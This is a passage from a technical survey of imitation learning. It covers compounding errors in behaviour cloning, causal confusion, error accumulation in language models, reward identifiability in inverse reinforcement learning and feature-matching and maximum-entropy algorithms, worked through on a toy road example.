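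### Where the errors come from

Ross and Bagnell's example of quadratic loss assumes a learner that errs with probability ε, without saying why it errs. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning would solve the example perfectly after one demonstration. So the example proves that a small ε can lead to a large loss, but not that behaviour cloning would have that ε.

Wang and colleagues list three possible causes of ε, which respond differently to more data. With too few demonstrations, the learner has to guess in states it hasn't seen, and more data reduces the error directly. Rajaraman and colleagues worked out the rate for problems with a finite number of states, |S|. If the expert is deterministic, the expected error of a cloned policy is at most about |S|/n, and putting that into the quadratic bound gives an imitation gap of at most about

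$$\frac{|S|\,T^2}{n}$$

A task twice as long therefore needs four times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee. They also proved that for every algorithm there is a problem on which it loses about this much, even if it may question the expert while it practises. In a state that never came up in training, the algorithm knows neither what the expert would do nor where each action leads. Knowing the transition rule does help, and reduces T² to at most $T^{3/2}$ when the expert is deterministic. (Foster and colleagues later removed the quadratic term for many realizable problems by analysing the logarithmic loss.)

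Another cause is imperfect optimisation, where the policy class contains a good policy and the data would identify it, but training doesn't find it. More demonstrations don't fix this, but a better optimiser or more computation might. A cloned policy that often errs on its own training data probably has this problem or the next one, because a shortage of demonstrations mostly causes a gap between training error and error on fresh demonstrations.

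The last cause is misspecification. Past a certain point, more data helps us measure the remaining error more precisely but doesn't reduce it. If the best available policy has ε = 0.001 and makes its errors at the first step of the cliff, the loss grows with the square of the horizon until T = 1,000, when the learner always falls. Wang and colleagues consider this the most fundamental of the three cases, because neither more data nor more computation removes it, and they recommend an interactive algorithm.

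### Policies that copy their own last action

Drivers rarely change what they are doing from one moment to the next. Suppose a recorded driver's choice between braking and not braking stays the same at 99% of steps. A policy that repeats the previous action then has an error of ε = 0.01 on the recordings, although it ignores the road and never stops braking once it starts. A policy that bases its actions on the road and makes a mistake at 2% of steps has twice that error but drives far better.

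Spencer and colleagues trace reports of this latching effect in steering, braking and acceleration back to 2006. Its cause is disputed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) attributes it to the learner mistaking what causes the driver's actions. The paper describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings, one with the dashboard in view and one with it masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The first network learns to brake when the light is on. This rule is nearly always right in the recordings but useless on the road, because the light is an effect of braking. Both networks have a low training loss, but only the second, which has less information, drives well.

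To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues took standard control tasks and Atari games and added the previous action to the policy's input. In the Atari games, they drew it on the screen as a small number. They compared these policies with identical networks that weren't given the previous action. All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, they had lower error on held-out data but played worse.

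De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from other researchers' driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network given the car's recent path predicted held-out driving data better than one without it (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But when the networks drove in the game, the one given the recent path covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had more collisions (an average of 6.5 against 3.4), though the spread in collisions was nearly as large as the averages. To fix this, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then finding the right subset by querying the expert or by trial runs with a reward.

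Spencer and colleagues accept that these failures occur but reject confounding as the explanation. A confounder, in the sense that matters for causal inference, is an unobserved common cause of two things. In these experiments, the policy could observe everything that influenced the expert, including the previous action. Behaviour cloning would therefore learn the right rule if it had unlimited data covering every state and a rich enough policy class. A recording contains moments when the driver starts to brake with the light still off, and enough of them would show that the light isn't the reason for braking. On this view, the copying comes from limited data or a misspecified policy class, and the damage comes from when the errors occur. The learner relies on a feature that predicts the expert's actions well on average. Its few errors are concentrated at the moments when the action should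 change, and each error then affects the next input.

Spencer and colleagues also repeated experiments in which de Haan and colleagues and others had found behaviour cloning weak. They report that it gave reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different model classes, which supports their explanation for those tasks. However, they concede that an unobserved cause would make it perform poorly even with infinite data.

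Who is right therefore depends on whether the learner sees what the expert saw. Suppose a driver brakes for a pedestrian who then disappears behind a parked van. In the recording, the lit brake light is evidence that someone is there, because this driver only brakes for a reason. When the learner is driving, the light is on because the learner braked, perhaps by mistake, so it is no evidence of a pedestrian. The same input now requires a different action, so this is no longer covariate shift, and more recordings of the same type don't help. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) models the brake example this way, with the hazard as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light, but acknowledges that the experiments in dispute had no explicit hidden causes. Spencer and colleagues seem to be right when the input includes everything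 relevant, though real cars probably face some situations of each kind.

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes by how much feedback can worsen performance. In the easy regime, the problem is realizable, so enough data drives ε to zero and behaviour cloning suffices. In the hard regime, the problem is misspecified and the learner reaches states the expert never visits. Without further access to the expert, error then unavoidably grows on the order of εT² in the worst case.

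The intermediate regime, which they call "Goldilocks", is also misspecified, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally. Let C be the largest number of times more often that the learner visits any state than the expert does. Learner B on the toy road spends 7.5% of its time on the shoulder, so an expert who spent 1.5% of the time there would give a ratio of 5 for that state. An expert who never leaves the lane makes C infinite. The learner's error on its own states is at most Cε, and each error costs at most μ if the expert could recover from it, so the imitation gap of behaviour cloning is at most

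$$\min\left(\mu C \varepsilon T,\ \varepsilon T^2\right)$$

With T = 100, ε = 0.001, μ = 1 and C = 5, this gives 0.5 instead of 10. Spencer and colleagues propose to remove C as well. They run the learner in a simulator, estimate how often it visits each state, and give more weight to demonstration steps from states where the learner spends more time than the expert. The method needs a good simulator and good estimates of the ratio of the learner's time to the expert's in each state, but it doesn't require asking the expert anything further.

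They speculate that many real problems are of the intermediate type, and offer better evidence that the usual benchmarks are easy. With 25 demonstrations, behaviour cloning's average score over seven training runs matched the expert's 500 on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and was 4,605 against the expert's 4,487 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Its weakest result was on the four-legged Ant, where it averaged 3,353 against the expert's 4,186, though both scores varied widely. Behaviour cloning barely suffers from compounding errors on these tasks, so good scores on them are poor evidence that a method prevents such errors.

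### Language models and their own mistakes

A language model is trained to predict each token from the correct text before it, but in use it predicts from text it wrote itself. The older name for this mismatch is exposure bias. (In research on recommenders, the same term refers to the gaps in the log.) Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 result by Kääriäinen about a predictor trained with the previous correct output as its input. The result applies to a string of bits in which each bit depends on the one before, so that a slip makes every later bit wrong until another slip reverses it. If the predictor slips with probability ε at each bit, bit t is wrong with probability $(1-(1-2\varepsilon)^t)/2$. With ε = 0.001 and 100 bits, the expected number of wrong bits is 4.7, compared with 0.1 if every prediction started from the correct previous bit.

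If a model gets each token right with probability p, an output of T tokens is entirely right with probability $p^T$, which is 37% for p = 0.999 and T = 1,000. A well-known argument concludes from such calculations that long outputs are hopeless. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) associates these calculations with the computer scientist Yann LeCun and points out that they assume accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects itself. The paper also uses the formula to find the length at which the success rate falls to one half, which is ln(0.5)/ln(p). That length is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so an improvement of 0.9 percentage points makes the feasible task ten times as long.

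Even under those assumptions, the errors don't compound in the sense of the quadratic bound. When the only reward is 1 for a flawless output, R is 1, and the chance of failure is at most εT. The pessimism comes mostly from assuming that a model can't recover from a wrong token. A model can recover if it notices a wrong intermediate result and recalculates.

The assumption that errors are independent also fails in the other direction, when errors become more likely as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B,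 the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, even though each addition was checked against the model's own previous total so that earlier errors didn't count again.

The fall in accuracy could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' past answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. This drop was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. More errors in the history lowered accuracy further, and using larger models did not prevent this. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors self-conditioning. It is a clean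 case of covariate shift, because the researchers set the inputs themselves and the correct way to do the next sum is the same whatever the history contains. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation continues an error-filled text with more errors.

Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which reason at length before they answer, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that they were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at the task. In 2015, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a way to reduce exposure bias, so that a model would learn to correct its own mistakes. The other possible reason is that the models' earlier reasoning was no longer in the context, so they approached each turn afresh. The experiment doesn't separate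 these explanations, but removing earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning in models without thinking, which supports the second. Asking those models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

Later experiments suggest that errors in the context only partly explain why long tasks go wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models process a stream of records and separately tracked how well they recognised records they had seen before, processed the current record, and kept a running count. The models made no counting errors, although mistakes could be expected to accumulate there because each update relied on their own previous output. Processing also stayed roughly stable. Errors in recognising duplicates rose because the models had to remember records from further back and more often mistook new records for old ones. Recognition did not get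 worse at a constant distance, so this rise is more a memory problem than a compounding one. A list of the codes already seen reduced the errors somewhat, but after the researchers began repeating the rules before each step, duplicate errors appeared in every run within 25 steps.

*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) hypothesizes that a model's own earlier output can harm its performance even when that output is irrelevant to the current problem. If so, a model with a short context can act as the expert for the same model with a long one. The proposed procedure compresses the context and trains the model, without outside supervision, to behave as it would with only a short one.

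Whether an agent recovers from a mistake also depends on feedback from its environment. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined failed runs and found that most failures began with errors of reasoning and planning, though these were not the most frequent errors. Software agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway because feedback from the environment exposed them. Agents that operate a computer through its screen noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck without such feedback.

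## What demonstrations can and cannot reveal about a reward

On the toy road, the expert's recordings contained no shoulder states, so a cloned policy had nothing to copy there. A learner that knew the expert's reward was for being in the lane, and knew how steering moves the car, could work out that it should steer left on the shoulder. This depends on how much of the reward the learner can infer from the expert's behaviour.

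### The inverse problem

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins with an easy case. The expert is optimal, and the learner knows the transition rule and the expert's whole policy, including what the expert would do in states it never reaches. The task is to find the reward functions that make that policy optimal.

In this version the episode never ends, and a reward k steps ahead counts for only $\lambda^k$ of its value, where the discount factor λ is between 0 and 1. (Most papers write it as γ.) Suppose the reward depends only on the state, so that r is a list with one number per state. Let $P_{\pi^*}$ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the expert acts, and $P_a$ the matrix when the action is always a. A state's value under the expert is its own reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which gives $V = (I - \lambda P_{\pi^*})^{-1} r$. The expert is optimal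 if no action leads, on average, to a more valuable next state than the expert's own choice. For every action a, and in every state, this requires

$$(P_{\pi^*} - P_a)(I - \lambda P_{\pi^*})^{-1} r \;\ge\; 0$$

If r is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any expert, because all policies are equally good. Ng and Russell call it degeneracy when many rewards fit the demonstrations, and suggest picking the reward under which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives by the most. This rule excludes the zero reward, but it is the designer's choice rather than something learned from the data.

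On the toy road, let λ be 0.9 and let the expert steer left everywhere. The condition then reduces to two requirements:

$$r_{\text{shoulder}} \le r_{\text{lane}}, \qquad r_{\text{grass}} \le 0.9\,r_{\text{lane}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{shoulder}}$$

A reward of 1 in the lane and 0 elsewhere satisfies both, and so does the same reward with 0.9 on the grass.

Rewards that also depend on the action leave even more freedom. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, restate Ng and Russell's result for episodes with a fixed horizon. Every compatible reward has the form

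$$r_t(s,a) = V_t(s) - \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s') - A_t(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\left[\text{the expert never takes } a \text{ in } s\right]$$

for some numbers $V_t(s)$ and some penalties $A_t(s,a) \ge 0$. At each step of the toy road, the reward consists of six numbers (three states times two actions). The formula also has six free numbers, three values and three penalties. Watching an optimal expert therefore rules out some rewards without fixing any one of the six numbers.

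### Many rewards for the same driving

The simplest ambiguity is scale. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change which policy is best on this road. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, regard this as harmless because it preserves the order of preferences. The ambiguity could still cause trouble for a designer who wants to weigh the inferred reward against something else, such as fuel.

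A less obvious ambiguity is potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that one can give each state any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

$$F(s,s') = \lambda\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

without changing the optimal policy. Over a whole rollout the additions cancel, because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign on arrival and once with a minus sign on departure. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and no action affects that. They also showed that any other addition to the reward can change the best policy unless we assume more about the environment.

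Suppose the true reward is 1 in the lane and 0 elsewhere, and give the shoulder a potential of 10 and the other states 0. Steering right in the lane now earns 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The full shaped reward is:

| | Steer left | Steer right |
|---|---|---|
| Lane | 1 | 10 |
| Shoulder | −10 | −10 |
| Grass | 9 | 0 |

The reward appears to favor leaving the lane. But a car that leaves loses 10 on the next step, and steering left everywhere is still the best policy.

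States that the expert never visits add another ambiguity. Recordings of this expert show only the lane, so they can't show that it would also steer left on the grass. The reward could be 1 in the lane, 0 on the shoulder and 1.1 on the grass. Staying in the lane would then be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while crossing to the grass and remaining there would be worth only 9.91, because the car spends one step on the shoulder. A driver with this reward would stay in the lane even though the grass has a higher reward, and would produce the same recordings.

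Now let the learner use each of these rewards on a narrower road with no shoulder, where steering right in the lane puts the car straight onto the grass and steering left brings it back:

| Reward | Best driving on the old road | Best driving on the narrow road | True total reward on the narrow road |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | Stay in the lane | Stay in the lane | 10 |
| Same, but 1.1 on the grass | Stay in the lane | Drive onto the grass and stay there | 1 |
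| Shaped reward from the table above | Stay in the lane | Weave between lane and grass | 5.3 |

The shaped reward fails here because the learner stored it by state and action, which built in the old road's transitions. Steering right in the lane still earns the bonus for reaching the shoulder, although the car no longer goes there. If the learner had stored the bonus by where the car lands, the shaping would have remained harmless. A cloned policy that had learned only to steer left in the lane would earn the full 10.

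### Why a reward might transfer better than a policy

Ng and Russell nevertheless regarded the reward as the most transferable description of a task, a view that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* recounts. The argument has four premises:

1. The expert acts to earn a high total reward, and its reward function stays the same in the new situation.
2. A policy combines the reward with the dynamics, so it can become wrong when the dynamics change even though the reward has not.
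3. Demonstrations reveal the reward well enough to rank policies in the new situation.
4. The learner knows or can explore the new dynamics, and can find a good policy for the inferred reward.

If all four are true, the learner will do well in the new situation. Suppose a mechanic wires the steering backwards, so that steering left moves the car towards the grass. A cloned policy keeps steering left and leaves the lane at once, while a learner that has the true reward and knows about the wiring steers right.

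This example supports the claim that policies go out of date, which few people dispute. The narrow road is a counterexample to the claim that demonstrations reveal enough about the reward. (Finding a good policy for each candidate reward can also be expensive, which is a separate problem.)

Seeing the expert in more than one environment can help. Most of the theory here assumes a noisy expert, who takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. In the standard model, an action's probability is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where Q includes a bonus for keeping future choices random. The noise is useful to the learner, since an action that the expert takes three times as often as another must have a Q-value higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. An optimal expert reveals only which action is better. In the noisy model, the reward satisfies

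$$r(s,a) = \ln \pi^*(a \mid s) + V(s) - \lambda \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

The learner can estimate the first term by counting actions. V is unknown, and choosing its value in each state gives exactly the freedom that shaping allows.

If the learner also sees the expert under different dynamics, it has a second equation of this kind for the same r. Setting the two equal eliminates r and leaves |S| × |A| equations in 2|S| unknowns, where |A| is the number of actions. If the dynamics differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites results that as few as two environments can suffice. A change in the discount factor can have the same effect as a change in dynamics, but a designer cannot easily change how patient a human driver is.

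A single demonstration on the narrow version of the toy road would rule out both wrong rewards, because the expert would stay in the lane, whereas a driver optimizing either wrong reward would leave it.

How much ambiguity a designer can tolerate depends on how the reward will be used. If the car will only drive on the old road, all three rewards in the table are good enough. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) lists, for each type of data, the changes to a reward that would not show up in it, so a designer can check whether any of them would matter for the task.

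### Demonstrators who are not rational

Even with demonstrations from many environments, the learner needs a model of how the expert turns a reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the planner, a function p that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner includes the expert's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner observes only the resulting policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward from it.

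Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward fits any policy if the planner is unrestricted. For a driver who stays in the lane, at least three explanations fit perfectly. The driver may want to be in the lane and steer well, want nothing and steer that way out of habit, or want to be out of the lane and always choose the worst action for that purpose. The last explanation reverses both the reward and the planner, and the two reversals cancel in every environment. Watching the driver on more roads therefore can't rule it out, although it could rule out the wrong rewards above.

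A policy's regret is its shortfall from the best policy under a given reward. Armstrong and Mindermann, building on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, show that for any policy the learner adopts, some reward that fits the behaviour would make its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help to identify the reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits the policy must contain enough information to produce it, so the pair's program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The explanation by habit adds only a few lines to the policy's program. A realistic account of a person, with wants and particular biases, contains more information than the policy does and is therefore longer.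 The reversed explanation is about as long as the realistic one, because it only flips two signs.

Program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and call their simplicity results semi-formal. But only an odd language would need much code to flip two signs, so the reversed explanation is hard to dismiss as too complex.

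"Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" concludes that the learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that it can't get from observation. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when the aim is to imitate, a wrong reward is acceptable if it helps to reproduce the behaviour. The error matters when the aim is to find out what a person wants, or to do better than the person did.

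One reply to the impossibility result is to learn the planner from additional data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the reward in separate steps, but according to Skalse and Abate they met significant practical difficulties. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead trains a model to predict rewards directly from behaviour, however flawed. This training needs examples with known rewards, information that behaviour alone doesn't contain. It then assumes that new demonstrators make the same sorts of mistakes as those in the examples.

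Another approach is to specify a more realistic model of human planning by hand. Most IRL methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, but psychologists have good evidence against both assumptions. Researchers have therefore built versions of IRL for people who overweight the near future or dislike risk. These models will never be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred reward.

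Suppose a driver on the original toy road has a discount factor of 0.5 and values the lane at 1, the shoulder at 0 and the grass at 1.8. The driver stays in the lane because staying is worth 2 and crossing to the grass is worth 1.9. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers that the grass is worth at most 1.11. This rules out the true reward, and more recordings from the same road will not correct the error. On the narrow road, this driver would go straight onto the grass.

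The evidence on how common such failures are is mixed. Skalse and Abate describe experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of the demonstrator caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. *Supervised Reward Inference*, however, cites a theoretical result that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the reward. It also summarises earlier work by Skalse and Abate as showing that a wrong model almost always yields a wrong reward. Their 2024 paper gives exact conditions for how far a demonstrator can depart from each standard model before the inference fails. To use those conditions, a designer still has to know how real people depart from the model. Skalse and Abate also cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) in which a wrong assumption about the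 choices available to the demonstrator was sometimes catastrophic.

### The data needed to find all compatible rewards

We now set these doubts aside and assume the expert is optimal. No amount of data singles out one reward, so theorists ask how much data it takes to estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the expert is optimal. Below, η is the allowed error, each reward is at most 1 in absolute value, and the formulas omit constants and logarithms.

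Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that starts without knowing the dynamics. It moves through the environment, and in each state it reaches it can see what the expert would do. It therefore has two sources of error, its estimate of the expert's policy and its estimate of where actions lead. Their algorithm, AceIRL, plans its exploration to reduce the uncertainty that matters for policies that might still be optimal. It needs at most about

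$$\frac{T^5\,|S|\,|A|}{\eta^2}$$

samples, each a single step in the environment. Doubling the horizon multiplies this bound by 32.

One test used an environment with four paths that had different chances of moving forward, and a reward at the end of one. AceIRL needed about 10,800 samples to find a reasonably good policy, compared with 17,800 for random exploration and 24,200 for a simpler version of AceIRL that went wherever its uncertainty was greatest. A method that could sample any state without travelling there needed only 1,900, so most of the samples went toward reaching the right states. On a small grid world, random exploration did about as well as AceIRL.

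Zhao and colleagues asked whether this problem is harder than standard reinforcement learning, where the reward is given. Their answer is roughly that it isn't much harder. For a learner that has only recordings of the expert, they prove that about

$$n = \frac{T^3\,|S|^2}{\eta^2}$$

demonstrations are enough in the worst case. This resembles the known rate for standard reinforcement learning from fixed data, except for a factor of up to |S| that arises because the estimate must hold for all compatible rewards at once. They also recalculate the requirement of Lindner and colleagues' method on the same basis and find that it, too, grows with |S|². For learners that explore, they prove a lower limit that matches their own method in its dependence on |S|, |A| and η when there are at least as many actions as states.

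Their method lowers its reward estimates wherever data are scarce, because otherwise a planner might head for a rarely seen state whose reward happened to be overestimated. The guarantee covers only policies that mostly visit states in the data. *Offline Inverse RL* calls these coverage requirements too demanding, since observing the expert's actions ought to be enough to find at least one reward that makes the expert optimal.

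Finding the whole set takes far more data than copying the expert. With 100 states and a horizon of 10, Rajaraman and colleagues' bound for behaviour cloning gives an imitation gap of about 1 after 10,000 demonstrations. The formula above gives 10 million demonstrations at η = 1. The comparison is rough because both are worst-case bounds and they guarantee different things.

Methods whose data requirements grow with |S| are impractical for problems such as driving from camera images, where the number of states is practically unlimited. The usual remedy is to describe states and actions by a small number of features, d, and assume that both rewards and transitions are linear in those features. In standard reinforcement learning, this removes |S| from the bounds. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) proved in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that, under the same assumptions,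 the number of expert queries needed to learn the feasible set still grows at least in proportion to |S|, even if the learner can query the expert in any state. This dependence disappears if the learner already knows the expert's policy.

Lazzati and colleagues propose an easier goal. They score a reward by how far the expert falls short of the best policy under it:

$$C(r) = \max_\pi J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi^*)$$

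where $J_r$ is the expected total reward under r. The feasible set contains the rewards with C(r) = 0. In their example, a diner always chooses a muffin, and her true reward is 1 for a muffin, 0.99 for cake and −1 for vegetable soup. A guess that swaps the values of the muffin and the cake has C = 0.01. A guess that gives 1 to soup and −1 to the other two has C = 2. The feasible set excludes both guesses, although the first is nearly right. However, a third guess, 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for cake and 1 for soup, also has C = 0.01. The diner never reveals what she thinks of the alternatives, so a low score doesn't make a reward safe to use when the muffins run out.

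About $T^3 d/\eta^2$ demonstrations and $T^5 d^2/\eta^2$ episodes of exploration are enough for this goal, regardless of the number of states. The algorithm checks one candidate reward at a time instead of listing the whole set. Lazzati and colleagues did not test it experimentally and describe the linear assumptions as too strong for many real applications.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

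Villin and colleagues study the ambiguity that more data from one environment can't remove. Their learner has a fixed list of environments with different dynamics and chooses which one to use for the next demonstration. For a robotics lab, for instance, changing the weight or friction of an object costs far less than paying a skilled operator.

The learner warms up by taking each listed environment in turn until its reward estimate is reliable. It then repeatedly picks the environment where it would learn most about the parts of the reward that remain uncertain. After the warm-up, the worst loss across the listed environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of listed environments. In a new environment, the loss has a second term for the parts of the reward that matter there but that no listed environment reveals, and no number of demonstrations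 reduces this term.

These guarantees require finitely many states and actions, a reward that is linear in known features, and an expert that follows the noisy model above with a known noise level. If the expert departs from the model, the guarantees still hold, but with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal.

In the main experiment, Villin and colleagues generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations. The table gives each method's worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. The ten training environments differed from each other either to a similar degree or to varying degrees.

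| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One policy trained to be robust across environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

With demonstrations from a single environment, IRL transferred worse than behaviour cloning, although the usual argument for learning a reward is that it transfers better than a policy. When the training environments differed evenly, most of the improvement came from seeing several of them, since the robust policy, which infers no reward, also did well. Choosing the environments actively mattered most when they differed unevenly. The version without a warm-up did best, although the theory requires one, so the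 theory probably asks for a longer warm-up than is needed in practice.

A second experiment used 100 small mazes. Active choice without a warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same to it.

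The demonstrations in both experiments came from simulated experts that followed the assumed noise model exactly. The results are good evidence that varied dynamics resolve the ambiguity for such demonstrators, but they don't show how the method performs on people who are impatient or biased in ways the model leaves out.

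## How inverse reinforcement learning algorithms work

A learner can obtain as much reward as the expert without identifying the true reward function among those consistent with the expert's behavior. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed this for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. Later algorithms extended the idea to more complex rewards and larger problems.

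### Matching feature totals

A feature is a number that describes a state, such as 1 if the car is in the lane and 0 if it isn't. Let φ(s) be a list of k features, and suppose the true reward is w · φ(s) for some unknown weights w. The expected feature totals of a policy are

$$\bar\varphi(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varphi(s_t)\right]$$

Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, J(π) is the same weighted sum of the totals. If the weights have length at most 1 and the learner's totals are within a distance η of the expert's, then

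$$\left|J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)\right| = \left|w\cdot\left(\bar\varphi(\pi^*) - \bar\varphi(\hat\pi)\right)\right|$$
$$\le \|w\|\,\left\|\bar\varphi(\pi^*) - \bar\varphi(\hat\pi)\right\| \le \eta$$

The proof uses nothing about w except its length, so it covers every such reward, including the true one.

On the toy road, the two features are "in the lane" and "on the grass". The shoulder needs no feature, because the steps spent in the three states always add up to T. Over four steps, expert A has feature totals of (4, 0), learner B has (3.579, 0.120) and learner C has (3.719, 0). With a weight of 0.6 on the lane and −0.8 on the grass, A earns 2.4 and B earns about 2.05. B's totals are 0.438 away from A's, so B's reward can't fall more than that below A's under any weights of length 1. C's totals are 0.281 away. B and C have the same error rate on A's demonstrations, but their feature totals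 differ, and the learner can measure the difference by running both policies.

The choice of features matters. If the designer had listed only the grass, C would match the expert exactly and still lose 0.281 under a reward for being in the lane. Abbeel and Ng showed that when the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest approximation error.

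To find a policy with matching totals, their algorithm builds a list of policies. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin. It then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights and adds that policy to the list. It stops when the margin is at most η.

Suppose the first policy on the toy road always steers right, which gives totals of (1, 2). The expert's totals differ from these by (3, −2), so the algorithm picks weights in that direction, 0.83 for the lane and −0.55 for the grass. The best policy for these weights stays in the lane, and the algorithm stops. If the true reward was 1 in the lane and 0 elsewhere, the inferred reward wrongly penalizes grass, but the policy still drives correctly. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the "reward" in this algorithm as a classifier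 that distinguishes the expert from the policies found so far.

When the algorithm stops, at least one policy on the list does nearly as well as the expert under the true reward. A designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or have the learner pick one at random at the start of each episode, using probabilities that make the average totals match the expert's. The number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of features but not with the number of states.

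Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a simulator of highway driving. One of them drove in each of five styles for two minutes, and the algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each style. In the style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, the demonstrator was in a collision 11.7% of the time and the learner 13.3%. The learner matched the demonstrator's lane choice less closely, spending 32% of its time in the middle lane compared with the demonstrator's 47%. In the careful style, the demonstrator was in a collision 0% of the time and the learner 0.01%. Abbeel and Ng selected each policy by inspection and had no true reward to score it with, so the experiment shows that the method can reproduce a style but doesn't measure how well.

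### Maximum entropy

Many policies, or mixtures of policies, can have the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose among them in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by taking the most random distribution over rollouts that matches the expert's totals. Any other choice would favour some rollouts without a basis in the features.

Assume for now that the environment is deterministic. Let ξ be a rollout, φ(ξ) its feature totals, and P(ξ) its probability. The problem is to maximise the entropy −Σ P(ξ) ln P(ξ), subject to the average of φ(ξ) matching the demonstrations and the probabilities adding up to 1. With Lagrange multipliers w and ν for the two constraints, setting the derivative to zero gives

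$$-\ln P(\xi) - 1 + w\cdot\varphi(\xi) + \nu = 0$$

and therefore

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\,w\cdot\varphi(\xi)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\xi} e^{\,w\cdot\varphi(\xi)}$$

The multipliers w act as reward weights. Rollouts with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a rollout e times as likely.

The weights that satisfy the constraint are also the ones that make the demonstrations most probable. If $\tilde\varphi$ is the average of the feature totals in the demonstrations, the average log-likelihood and its gradient are

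$$L(w) = w\cdot\tilde\varphi - \ln Z(w), \qquad \nabla L(w) = \tilde\varphi - \sum_{\xi} P(\xi)\,\varphi(\xi)$$

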